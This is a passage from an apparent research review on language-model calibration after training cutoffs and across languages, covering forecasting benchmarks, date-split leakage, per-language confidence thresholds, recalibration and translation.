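The calibration error averages the squared distances between forecast and outcome rate. Its square root, a typical distance, fell from about 15 percentage points to 11. The 95% intervals for the two calibration errors overlap, so the improvement may be chance, but there is no sign of a deterioration. Resolution also fell, so the forecasts became less informative. The lower Brier score is not a sign of better forecasting. Uncertainty fell by 0.018, more than the score's whole improvement of 0.014, because the later outcomes were more lopsided and so easier to score well on.

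Again, the models seem to have had little knowledge to lose. Even on the earlier questions, resolution was only about a fifth of what complete knowledge of the outcomes would give, and the score of 0.207 was well above the 0.11 that models reached on Metaculus questions. Many of the Polymarket questions were probably too obscure for a model to have learned the result. Li, Li and Cong found some support for this in betting volume, a rough guide to a question's prominence. The Claude models scored slightly better on the most heavily traded questions than on the least traded ones before the boundary, and slightly worse after it.

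In the tests that measure calibration, accuracy hardly fell at the training cutoff, and the study that found a large drop in accuracy doesn't report calibration. Applying Murphy's decomposition to the Metaculus forecasts would show whether confidence falls along with accuracy when the loss of knowledge is large.

### How overconfident forecasts are

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports much worse calibration after the cutoff. The test, KalshiBench, consisted of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which closed in October or November 2025. Across five models, the published expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Nel concludes that reasoning makes calibration worse.

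A scoring problem probably explains much of this range. Each model was supposed to give a "yes" or "no" answer and then its confidence that the correct answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once, so it must usually have given its confidence in its own answer instead. A "no" with 90% confidence then counted as a 90% chance of "yes".

The problem doesn't affect the paper's separate figures for mean confidence. Recalculating them from the published bins shows that they use the larger of p and 1 − p for each question, which is the same under either reading of the prompt.

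| Model | "No" answers | "Yes" probabilities below 50% | Published ECE | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 69.3% | 73.8% | +4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 64.3% | 73.7% | +9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 67.1% | 79.4% | +12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 65.3% | 80.1% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 65.7% | 81.7% | +16.0 |

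Claude, which followed the instruction most closely, has by far the lowest ECE, and GPT-5.2, which followed it least, has the highest. The overconfidence gaps are smaller than the ECEs suggest, and with 300 questions Claude's gap could be due to chance. The models were still too confident when they were most sure, as between 15% (DeepSeek) and 32% (Qwen) of answers given with more than 90% confidence were wrong.

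The average gap of about 11 points is not much larger than the 9 points that Michael and colleagues found on English question sets where accuracy was higher. KalshiBench therefore gives no clear sign of a problem specific to events after the cutoff. It has no results from before the cutoff for comparison, although the full collection of 1,531 questions goes back to September 2021. The 300 questions also span only 46 days, and one political or financial surprise could have decided several of them at once, so the results are less certain than they would be with 300 independent questions.

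### When newer evidence arrives

A model that lacks recent knowledge can get it from a news article or a search, but it then has to change its forecast by the right amount. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, using 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a later news item. Each model gave a probability before and after seeing the news. They compared the change with that of the site's human forecasters over the same period rather than with the eventual outcome, because a good forecaster can raise a probability from 55% to 70% on good evidence and the event may still not happen.

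When the models stated probabilities, their forecasts moved in the same direction as the human forecasters', or stayed unchanged when the humans' did, in only 22% to 35% of cases. Many of the changes were too small or inconsistent. The two larger reasoning models did worse when shown all the news since the question opened instead of only the latest item. Part of the models' weakness is in turning evidence into a number, since the best model's agreement with the human forecasters rose from 34% to almost 49% when Yuan and colleagues asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all.

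The test disadvantages the models in two ways. They stated probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a shift of two or three percentage points. The researchers also converted the human forecasts with a formula that turns 90% into 0.70, so a model that copied the human forecast would look badly calibrated. This conversion affects the calibration figures but not the findings about direction. All six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

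CUSP reports results for larger models with unrestricted web search. On multiple-choice questions about advances after the cutoff, search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 82% to 92% and lowered its ECE from 4.1% to 2.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 72% to 81%, and its confidence rose by about as much. DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 57% to 76% but its confidence rose by only about three points, so its overconfidence gap fell from 33 points to 17. These models may often have found the paper that answered the question, and such a paper is much easier to weigh as evidence than a headline about an unsettled event.

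When Wu and colleagues limited the search to material from before the cutoff, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the later advances fell from 82% to 77%, and its overconfidence gap rose from about zero to five points. This result covers at most 123 advances and may be due to chance. If it holds, searching without finding the answer can make a model less accurate without changing its confidence.

### What forecasts say about recent facts

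There are good reasons to doubt that calibration on forecasts carries over to factual questions about events after the training cutoff, such as who won last month's election. "Will the governor win by November?" signals that the outcome is open, while "Who won?" implies that there is a known answer. Nel also told the models in the prompt that they were expert forecasters and should be calibrated. A model that gives 60% to the first question might name a winner with 95% confidence when asked the second. Llama-3.3-70B made a similar error in the test by Qian and colleagues, when it claimed to know financial figures from after its knowledge cutoff.

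Calibration depends on the information a forecaster has. A model whose training data end before an election has the same information about the result whether it is asked before the vote, when everyone is uncertain, or afterwards, when only the model is. If it should give a candidate a 60% chance of winning, it should also be 60% confident afterwards that the candidate won. Forecasting questions can therefore show whether a model can produce a suitable estimate, but not whether it uses that estimate when the question sounds like a request for a fact. A researcher could test this by asking about the same event in both forms. None of these forecasting studies does that, and all of them use English questions.

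Models may forecast worse when they misremember similar past events. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four recent commercial models whether they remembered the outcomes of 1,300 betting markets from 2023 and 2024. They compared each model's forecasts on other markets with its answers about the ten most similar past events. A forecast's squared error was about 0.02 higher for each of the ten events that the model misremembered instead of recalling with some errors of detail. It was only about 0.007 higher for each event that the model didn't remember.

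For unresolved events, the researchers measured error as the distance from the market price, which is itself an estimate. They also point out that sparse training data could cause both the false memories and the bad forecasts. Still, the pattern suggests that a gap in a model's knowledge harms its forecasts less than a wrong belief about something similar. The models were also less confident about outcomes they misremembered than about those they recalled correctly, so low confidence was some indication of a false memory.

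### Where the date split goes wrong

All of these comparisons assume that researchers know a model's true knowledge cutoff. If the developer's stated date is too late, the "before" questions include events the model never learned about, and if it is too early, the "after" questions include events the model did learn about. Either error makes the two sets more alike. A wrong date therefore can't easily explain a sharp jump at the stated cutoff, like those of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but it could partly explain why a difference is small, as in CUSP.

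*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly named November 15. This may have been a guess, since news reports in October already discussed the visit, but a test that relied on the model's denials would have missed the correct answer. The paper recommends a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer doesn't change the model afterwards. Even then, the system prompt can contain newer facts. The one for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned the US presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's training data ended in November 2024.

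A single cutoff date may also be too simple. Some developers' dates cover only the main body of training text, not the newer human feedback they add later. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but its documentation says that knowledge in some domains may stop in January 2025. For those domains, splitting events at the stated date would wrongly count 14 months of them as before the cutoff.

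Published tests don't always leave a margin for such errors. KalshiBench starts in October 2025, the month it lists as the cutoff for two of its five models. In the Polymarket study, the "after" questions begin on June 30, 2025, before the listed cutoffs of three of the four Claude models. About 42% of the "after" questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were settled before its January 2026 cutoff. The results for Claude Opus are much safer, because at least 97% of its "after" questions come after the model's cutoff, whichever version of Opus the split describes.

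The choice of questions can distort measured calibration even when all the events fall after the training cutoff. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen before 2036, each with a 30% chance, and five of the events have already happened. Only those five enter the test, all settled as "yes", because the other 95 questions are still open. A forecaster who correctly gave 30% to every question would appear far too cautious, because all the events in the test happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had been settled early like this. In another dataset, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew the date by which they had been settled. The paper's remedy is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

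*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) audited forecasts of cancer trials and found several leaks. Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, estimated the chance that each of 675 late-stage trials would run to completion instead of stopping early. With the full registry record, Claude reached an AUROC of 0.92 and GPT-5.5 reached 0.87, where AUROC measures how well the forecasts rank completed trials above stopped ones.

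Some of that came from the registry record, which for a stopped trial lists how many patients had joined before it stopped. Nobody could have known that number in advance. Dividing it by the planned enrolment gives an AUROC of 0.76 without any model, while planned enrolment alone does no better than chance.

The models also recognised many of the trials. Given only the design, without the title or enrolment, they returned the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of them. Sorting the trials by when their results were posted didn't solve this, because the models still returned the right number for 36% to 66% of those with results posted in 2025 or later. All 675 trials had finished collecting their main data before Claude's cutoff, so the outcomes could have been public well before the results were posted.

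Fezzi therefore assembled 136 trials whose status became final only after GPT-5.5's cutoff of December 1, 2025, and gave the models the last version of each record from before the change, without the enrolment figure. GPT-5.5's AUROC fell from 0.84 on the older trials, also without enrolment figures, to 0.65 on these, and Claude's fell from 0.90 to 0.72. Claude's cutoff is June 2026, so its training data could have included some of the new outcomes. But its AUROC was only 0.01 higher than GPT-5.5's on trials that became final between the two cutoffs, and 0.24 higher on those that became final after both. Memory of the outcomes would have made Claude's lead larger in the first group, although the second group has just 43 trials, nine of which stopped early.

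Leaks of this kind also affect recalibration. On the 675 older trials, Claude's forecasts had an ECE of 0.10, which Platt scaling reduced to 0.03. But that correction was fitted and tested on trials that the models often recognised. On new trials, Claude is much worse at distinguishing completed trials from stopped ones, so a corrected forecast of 95% would probably be too high.

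## What one confidence threshold does in different languages, and what narrows the gap

A system that serves people in many languages may use one confidence threshold for every language, acting alone when its confidence is above the threshold and passing other requests to a person. If the model is less confident in Swahili than in English, Swahili speakers wait for a person more often. If it is overconfident in Swahili, they get more wrong answers.

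### One threshold in 51 languages

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such a threshold, set at 0.9, on three commercial services: OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider. Each service takes a message and a multiple-choice question about it, and returns a probability for every option. The messages came from MASSIVE, a collection of English requests to a voice assistant with translations into 50 languages. The question, always in English, asked which of 59 things the user wanted, such as setting an alarm or playing music. Each service received the same 1,000 requests in all 51 languages.

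In one example, gpt-6-luna interpreted "hey siri what's the time" correctly in English, Swahili and Javanese. Its confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have got an immediate answer.

The researchers wrote their analysis plan before sending these requests. It fixed the sample, the services, the threshold and the main measure, which left little room to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. The main measure uses only the requests that a model answers correctly in both English and the other language:

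paired gap = share of English versions that reach 0.9 − share of the other versions that reach 0.9

The table gives its average over the 50 other languages, along with the results for English, Swahili and Javanese.

| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average paired gap (points) | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Coverage: English / Swahili / Javanese | 59% / 36% / 27% | 75% / 41% / 47% | 78% / 48% / 55% |
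| Accuracy: English / Swahili / Javanese | 78% / 66% / 64% | 88% / 71% / 70% | 88% / 71% / 73% |
| Selective error: English / highest of any language | 5.1% / 8.1% | 3.6% / 7.0% | 3.6% / 8.2% |
| ECE: lowest of any language / English / highest of any language | 2.2% / 4.0% / 5.7% | 2.4% / 3.6% / 8.8% | 3.5% / 3.8% / 9.4% |

The paired gap favoured English in all 150 combinations of service and language. With gpt-6-luna, it ranged from 2 points in Japanese to 37 in Javanese.

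In this test, speakers of other languages mostly lose time. The services made few errors when they acted alone, but they sent many correct answers to a person. The share of such answers among all requests follows from the other measures:

share correct but deferred = accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective error)

For gpt-6-luna in Swahili, this is 0.66 − 0.36 × (1 − 0.058) = 0.32, compared with 0.22 in English.

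On a harder task, the system acted alone less often in Urdu than in English at the same threshold, and it was also wrong more often when it did. Yao and colleagues gave gpt-6-luna 300 pairs of sentences per language and asked whether one sentence followed from the other. The system acted alone on 68% of the English pairs and 47% of the Urdu pairs. Of the answers it acted on, 11% were wrong in English and 29% in Urdu.

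### What calibration error leaves out

On the voice assistant requests, gpt-6-luna's ECE in other languages was never more than 1.8 points from its English value, and the study detected no difference. Coverage was as much as 32 points lower. The study could have missed a small difference in ECE, because the margin of error was typically 3.6 points. But coverage can differ this much even when calibration is perfect, as in a hypothetical model that answers 100 requests in each language:

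| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 0.95 confidence | 80, of which 76 are right | 40, of which 38 are right |
| Answers at 0.50 confidence | 20, of which 10 are right | 60, of which 30 are right |
| Accuracy | 86% | 68% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.9 | 80% | 40% |
| Selective error | 5% | 5% |
| Share of right answers above the threshold | 88% | 56% |

ECE is zero in both languages because confidence matches accuracy in each group, although the high-confidence group is twice as large in English.

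In this example, the model should be less confident in Swahili because it is less accurate there. It gives a confidence of 0.50 to 60 Swahili answers, and 30 of them are right. Right answers therefore clear the threshold less often in Swahili, even without any calibration error. Similarly, the paired gap that Yao and colleagues measured shows that speakers of different languages get unequal service, but it doesn't show that the confidence is wrong.

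The researchers tried to allow for accuracy by recalculating every language's coverage as if 75% of its answers were right:

0.75 × share of right answers above the threshold + 0.25 × share of wrong answers above it

English still led the average language by 7 to 9 points. However, this formula does not remove the effect of harder requests, because it changes how many answers are right but keeps the lower confidence that came with those requests. Applied to the hypothetical model, it gives 73% in English and 43% in Swahili, a gap of 30 points even though the model is perfectly calibrated in both languages.

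ECE can also miss a loss in ranking. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, another commercial service of this kind, on sentiment and emotion in Indonesian and the country's regional languages. Contrary to their prediction, its ECE was no higher in the regional languages, but its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones less well on all three test sets.

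### Coverage at the same error rate

A fairer comparison sets the same error limit for every language and measures how many requests the system can then handle. Yao and colleagues split the 1,000 requests in half at random, 200 times. Each time, they used one half to find the lowest threshold for each language that kept selective error at or below 5%, then measured coverage on the other half. The original plan did not include this analysis.

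English coverage was 58% with gpt-6-luna, 81% with Microsoft's service and 87% with Perplexity's, while the other languages averaged 41%, 63% and 68%. English therefore led by 17 to 19 points, up from 11 to 14 points at the common threshold of 0.9 (averaging the published figures for each language). The lead changed because the 0.9 threshold had allowed different error rates. Microsoft's and Perplexity's services had error rates below 5% in English, so their English thresholds could fall. With gpt-6-luna, coverage in the average language had to fall to meet the target.

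Grimbly used a similar measure on AfriMMLU, the exam questions in 16 African languages. It allowed each model the error rate it had when it answered every English question, so a model that got 69% right in English could get at most 31% of its answers wrong in Hausa. By definition, English coverage is 100%. In the African languages, the seven models could answer only 7.6% of the questions on average within that limit (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%). Coverage was highest in Swahili, at about 20%.

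Low accuracy explains about half of the shortfall. Suppose a model's confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one. The system could accept all the right answers and then add wrong ones until it reached the permitted error rate, which gives

highest possible coverage = accuracy in the language / required accuracy

With average accuracies of 35% in the African languages and 69% in English, this is about 51%, close to the 50.8% that Grimbly reports. It falls from there to 7.6% because confidence ranks answers badly. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Grimbly used the same answers to choose the thresholds and to calculate the results.

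A larger model helps less than its higher accuracy suggests. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 covers 7% of the African questions, compared with 5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model is more accurate in the African languages, but its English error rate is also lower, at 18% instead of 31%, which makes the standard stricter.

The same formula gives the coverage that perfect ranking would allow at a 5% error target. For gpt-6-luna, which was 78% accurate in English and averaged 74% in the other languages, that coverage is 82% and 78%. English would then lead by 4 points instead of the measured 17. For the other two services, it would lead by 6 to 8 points instead of 18 or 19. Most of English's lead therefore comes from confidence ranking answers better in English. Harder requests in the other languages could still be the cause, since confidence also ranks answers to hard English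 questions badly.

All the non-English messages in MASSIVE are translations, and the English originals have been public since 2022, so the models may have seen the originals in training. To check whether this favoured English, Yao and colleagues used 622 requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages, with human translations into English. Among requests that a model got right in both languages, its confidence still passed the 0.9 threshold more often on the English version, by 25 percentage points for Perplexity's service, 33 for Microsoft's and 29 for gpt-6-luna. The advantage of English therefore doesn't depend on English being the original. But accuracy was also 19 to 35 points higher on the English translations, so this test doesn't separate the effect of language from that of difficulty either.

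### Recalibrating each language

Platt scaling keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it can lower ECE without raising coverage at a given error rate. Grimbly fitted it separately for each model and language on half of the AfriMMLU questions and tested it on the other half. In the African languages, ECE fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions the models could answer at their English error rate stayed at 7.5%.

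A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. A model gives 50 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 20 are right, and 50 at 0.7, of which 15 are right. Its ECE is the average of 0.5 and 0.4, or 0.45. Platt scaling can move the confidences to 0.4 and 0.3, which match the accuracies exactly and bring ECE to zero. But the 50 most confident answers are the same as before, and 60% of them are still wrong. If the system may make at most 31% errors, it can't answer any of the questions before or after scaling.

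Recalibration is still useful. With the raw confidence, a system with a threshold of 0.8 would accept the first 50 answers, 30 of them wrong. After recalibration, it would send all 50 to a person, and the operator could see that the model is not ready for that language. The system can accept a larger share of answers at the same error rate only if the ranking of answers by confidence improves, as it did for some models with LACE and may with reasoning in English.

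Du and colleagues tested how many labelled examples recalibration needs by fitting one temperature per language for 25 decision models. Without correction, the average ECE across 13 languages was 4.1%. It was still 4.1% with 50 examples, but fell to 3.5% with 100, 3.2% with 200 and 2.9% with 500.

A temperature fitted on 500 English examples lowered ECE to 3.8% in the other languages, but it overcorrected and left the models underconfident by 2.1 points on average. For two models built on Qwen3.5, every temperature the researchers tried made calibration worse, and the English temperature raised ECE from 4.8% to 13.6%. A correction that works in English therefore needs to be checked in each new language, even if the developer has too few examples to fit a separate correction.

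### A threshold for each language

Setting a separate threshold for each language can control the error rate, but the model then defers more often in the languages where it does worst. Vangala and Vangala (2026) tested this on news articles and tweets in African languages in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*. Their classifier is much simpler than a language model, using only the frequencies of words and short strings of letters, but their method works with any model that returns probabilities.

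The method, called conformal prediction, uses labelled examples to find a cut-off. For each example, it computes

score = 1 − probability of the correct label

and takes as q the value that about 90% of the scores do not exceed. For a new article, the system keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − q. It acts alone if exactly one label remains and otherwise defers to a person. If new articles resemble the examples, the correct label is among those kept at least 90% of the time. A wrong automatic label requires the system to have dropped the correct one, so at most 10% of all articles should get a wrong automatic label.

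When Vangala and Vangala computed one q from all the languages together, the guarantee held on average but failed in Somali. The system labelled about 90% of Somali news articles by itself and got a fifth of those wrong, so nearly 19% of all Somali articles received a wrong automatic label. With a cut-off fitted to Somali, 94% of the automatic labels were right, but 43% of the articles went to a person, up from 9.5%. For tweets in Amharic and Xitsonga, the share sent to a person was about 85%.

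A cut-off shared across languages is especially risky in a language missing from the training data. With a shared cut-off, the system labelled 9% of tweets in Oromo without sending them to a person, and it was right on 34% of those, about as often as if it had guessed among the three labels. With a cut-off set for Oromo, it sent 97% of the tweets to a person.

Vangala and Vangala conclude that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language are enough. Du and colleagues similarly found that with 50, 200 and 500 examples per language, thresholds aimed at 95% accuracy achieved 93.7%, 94.7% and 94.9% on new items. But coverage was lower in the other languages, averaging 73% and dropping to 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English.

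Yao and colleagues needed many more examples because they asked for a stronger guarantee. Their thresholds for each language also hit the 5% error target on average, but any one threshold missed it on new requests about half the time. An operator who serves only Swahili speakers needs to know that the Swahili threshold itself is safe.

They therefore also tested thresholds statistically, and accepted one only if the data gave 90% confidence that its true error rate was at most 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n automatic answers would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 10% at n = 45. An operator therefore needs at least 45 automatic answers if none are wrong, and more if any are. Because the system defers many requests, the operator needs many more labelled examples than automatic answers.

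With 300 labelled requests per language, the procedure approved a threshold in 63% of cases for Microsoft's service, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for gpt-6-luna. With 500, the shares were 87%, 78% and 18%. The approved thresholds again favoured English. With 500 labels per language, Perplexity's service handled 78% of requests in English and an average of 46% in the other languages, counting a language without an approved threshold as zero.

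Whatever the guarantee, the system has to recognise which language a message is in, and language identification is less reliable for languages with little text. The labelled examples also have to resemble the messages that users will send. When Vangala and Vangala fitted the cut-offs on one official part of the tweet collection and tested them on another, the cut-offs kept the correct label for only 80% of Moroccan Arabic tweets instead of the promised 90%.

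### Translating requests into English

Translation improved coverage the most. Yao and colleagues had another model, gpt-5.4-mini, translate the 50,000 non-English requests into English, then sent the translations to the same three services with the same question. Each cell in the table gives the result before and after translation.

| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
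| Average paired gap at 0.9 (points) | 11.2 / 0.8 | 11.7 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 1.4 |
| Swahili coverage at 0.9 | 36% / 58% | 41% / 72% | 48% / 76% |
| Swahili selective error at 0.9 | 5.8% / 7.1% | 5.2% / 4.8% | 4.0% / 6.1% |
| Average accuracy outside English | 74% / 76% | 80% / 85% | 82% / 85% |
| English lead in coverage at a 5% error target (points) | 17.3 / 13.7 | 18.0 / 6.7 | 18.9 / 10.8 |

At the fixed threshold, the gap almost disappeared. At a common error rate, a good part of it remained, and the improvement for gpt-6-luna could be due to chance. The two results differ because translation raises confidence more than it improves the answers. With gpt-6-luna, Swahili coverage rose by 22 points, but the error rate among those answers rose too. A translation can be fluent but have the wrong meaning, and the service then receives an ordinary English request with no sign of a problem. This may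 explain some of the extra errors, although the study doesn't test it.

MASSIVE is a favourable test for translation, because translating its requests into English may recover the originals. About 18% of the translations were identical to the English request apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing. Without these, the paired gap still fell by 7 to 10 points. The requests that native speakers wrote in African languages are a better check, since they have no English original. On 640 requests in each of five languages, machine translation raised coverage from 60% to 78% for gpt-6-luna, from 43% to 81% for Microsoft's service and from 66% to 85% for Perplexity's. Accuracy also rose, by 5, 22 and 10 points respectively.

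Translation helped less on exam questions. Grimbly translated the African-language versions of AfriMMLU into English with NLLB-200, an open translation model from 2022. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points and AUROC by 0.06. The AUROC gain is about what Grimbly's curve of AUROC against accuracy predicts for that rise in accuracy. Translation seems to have made the questions easier for the models, and there is no sign that it separately improved their confidence estimates.

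Translating into languages other than English may also help. Fadli and colleagues gave Jev the Indonesian version of sentences in regional languages, and its accuracy rose by up to 37 points, with the largest gains in languages unlike Indonesian. These gains are an upper limit, because people wrote the Indonesian sentences and a machine translation would contain more errors. Translation quality also limits how much the method helps the languages that need it most. In the test by Yao and colleagues, Khmer had the lowest coverage after translation with all three services, between 45% and 60%.

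Translation, unlike a separate threshold, needs no labelled examples, but it adds a model call and a delay to every request. It may also do harm when the request depends on local knowledge. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, GPT-5.5 recalled such knowledge better in the original language than in English. The good results on MASSIVE may not carry over to questions about local law or customs, because asking a voice assistant for the time requires no local knowledge.

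### Passing hard questions to a larger model

Some systems send low-confidence questions to a larger model rather than to a person. Users whose questions are sent on then get better answers, so the disadvantage shifts to users for whom the small model is confident and wrong.

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, paired small models (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) with larger ones (3 to 4 billion) from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. They tested the pairs on three multiple-choice tests in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. For each pair and test, they pooled the four languages and passed the half of the questions on which the smaller model was least confident to the larger model. They measured confidence as the difference in probability between the top two options.

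The share of questions sent to the larger model varied by language. The gap between the highest and lowest shares ranged from 3 to 30 percentage points across the nine combinations of test and model family. English had the lowest share in five of them, Bangla in three and Urdu in one. On average, 44% of English questions went to the larger model, compared with 51% to 53% in the other languages.

The combined system was 61% accurate in English and between 48% and 52% accurate in the other three languages. Hossen and colleagues conclude that English is the most clearly disadvantaged, which is true of access to the larger model but not of accuracy. The small models are better in English, so it may be appropriate for a router to send fewer English questions to the larger model.

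The researchers also tried passing on half of the questions in each language, which removed the difference in access. Overall accuracy showed no statistically significant change in seven of the nine combinations. But average accuracy rose by 1.4 points in English and fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points in the other languages, so the gap in results widened slightly.

How much the router helps depends on whether low confidence identifies mistakes that the larger model can correct. On a reading test and a topic test, using confidence to choose which questions go to the larger model raised accuracy by 1.4 to 5.6 points over choosing them at random. On a harder exam, it was no better than random choice for two of the three families. The small models got 63% to 86% wrong even among the fifth of exam answers with the highest confidence, and a router that keeps high-confidence answers would never send those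 questions to the larger model.

The second model can be small and specialized. In the Indonesian study, Fadli and colleagues sent the 10% to 30% of decisions in which Jev was least confident to IndoBERT, a small model they had trained on labelled examples from the regional languages. The combination was at least as accurate as the better of the two models alone. Sending the uncertain decisions to a large language model instead matched the accuracy of using that model alone and cost 24% to 77% less. IndoBERT has no fee per request, but it needs labelled data. In nine of ten regional languages, classifiers trained on labelled examples needed more than 500 of them to match Jev, which used none.

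## How to test language and date together

A developer who wants a separate threshold or correction for Swahili needs labelled Swahili questions, and most of those available are about facts that have stayed the same for years. A threshold that works on those questions may fail on questions about this year. Separate tests of language and date can't show whether it will, because the two problems could add up or could make each other worse.

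Multilingual studies of confidence, such as those by Kyriakou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, have tended to use facts that don't change. Qian and colleagues and Wu and colleagues compared confidence before and after a cutoff, but only in English.

### What a single English score leaves out

When a benchmark mixes several groups of questions, its overall overconfidence gap is a weighted average:

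pooled gap = Σ (group's share of the questions) × (group's gap)

Suppose 95% of the questions are old and in English, with a calibration gap of 3 points, and 5% are recent and in Swahili, with a gap of 35 points. The pooled gap is 4.6 points, which looks small.

The expected calibration error (ECE) across all languages can be zero even when a model is miscalibrated in each one. Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 85% of the time in English and 35% of the time in Swahili. If nine in ten questions are in English, its overall accuracy is exactly 80% and its ECE is zero. If half are in English, its accuracy is 60% and its ECE is 0.20, although the model is the same. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, give this dependence on the choice of test questions as one reason why calibration is not a sufficient standard for judging confidence.

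Pooling hides differences in accuracy too. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy across the 91 languages that Romanou and colleagues tested, but another model beat it in 36 of them, by a statistically significant margin in eight.

ConfidenceBench, a test of stated confidence by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, shows that calibration can vary widely by question type within English alone. It has 50 questions each on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact wording and unknowable facts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and exact-word questions but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. The results are split by question type but not by language or date, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that these results may not hold in other languages.

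The unknowable questions don't test how a model handles recent events, even though the one about the Madrid kiosk concerns a day in April 2026. A model would know no more about the kiosk's colour on a day before its cutoff. The oddness of the question is also a reason for doubt, and that reason is missing from an ordinary question such as "Who is Tanzania's finance minister?"

Models usually gave 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, the accuracy expected from guessing, but the better models were right far more often than that. The answer options probably contained clues. Questions about events after a model's cutoff can have the same problem when one option is an obvious favourite, so a low-confidence answer to them isn't necessarily well calibrated.

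An undated benchmark published in 2020 also can't test a model released in 2026 on events after the model's cutoff. The benchmark's facts have had years to spread across the web, so the model may have read many of them hundreds of times.

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card or model card. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists multilingual tests among its capability evaluations. The card for the older Claude Mythos Preview treats calibration as part of honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of that card. A reader can't work out how well calibrated a model is in each language from a multilingual accuracy score and an overall calibration score. To judge calibration in Swahili on recent facts, a reader would need to know the confidence signal, the number of Swahili questions and their dates relative to the cutoff. According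 to a note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an absence of observed failures in alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. Similarly, a good calibration score in English doesn't establish that a model is well calibrated in other settings.

### Quiz questions by language and decade

Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, broke results down by both language and date, though they measured accuracy instead of confidence. They tested 30 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on four-option questions from an online quiz collection. Of these questions, 3,300 exist in English, French, Italian, Spanish, German and Dutch, and another 5,340 exist only in French.

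Average accuracy was 51% in English and French and between 45% and 47% in the other four languages. For 52% of the questions, on average, a model was right in some of the six languages and wrong in others. The breakdown by date covers only the French questions.

| Period the question concerns | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No particular period | 1,742 | 54% |
| Historical | 1,652 | 61% |
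| 1950s | 218 | 58% |
| 1960s | 280 | 54% |
| 1970s | 316 | 54% |
| 1980s | 646 | 49% |
| 1990s | 713 | 51% |
| 2000s | 1,277 | 52% |
| 2010s | 1,601 | 49% |
| 2020s | 195 | 51% |

Mosolova and Seddah conclude that models do worse on more contemporary questions. Accuracy is lower on questions about recent decades than on historical ones, but it doesn't fall steadily. It drops to 49% for the 1980s and stays within three points of that afterwards. A training cutoff cannot explain the low score for the 1980s.

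Mosolova and Seddah suggest that encyclopedias and school materials repeat older facts more often. Recent questions also include more popular culture and news, on which the models were weak in general. The dates are approximate. A language model assigned the periods, and two people who checked 100 questions found about 80% of the labels correct.

The study therefore supports the worry that old questions make a model look better than it is. It can't show whether recent facts are harder for a model in a low-resource language, because all six languages have plenty of text and the researchers did not split the questions at each model's cutoff. Their scoring method computes a probability for every option, so the same runs could also supply a confidence signal.

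### Four groups of questions

The simplest test that varies both language and date has four groups of questions, or cells: English and Swahili, each from before and after the model's effective cutoff. The table gives invented results.

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: mean confidence | 83% | 70% | −13 |
| English: accuracy | 80% | 55% | −25 |
| English: overconfidence gap | 3 points | 15 points | +12 |
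| Swahili: mean confidence | 77% | 75% | −2 |
| Swahili: accuracy | 65% | 40% | −25 |
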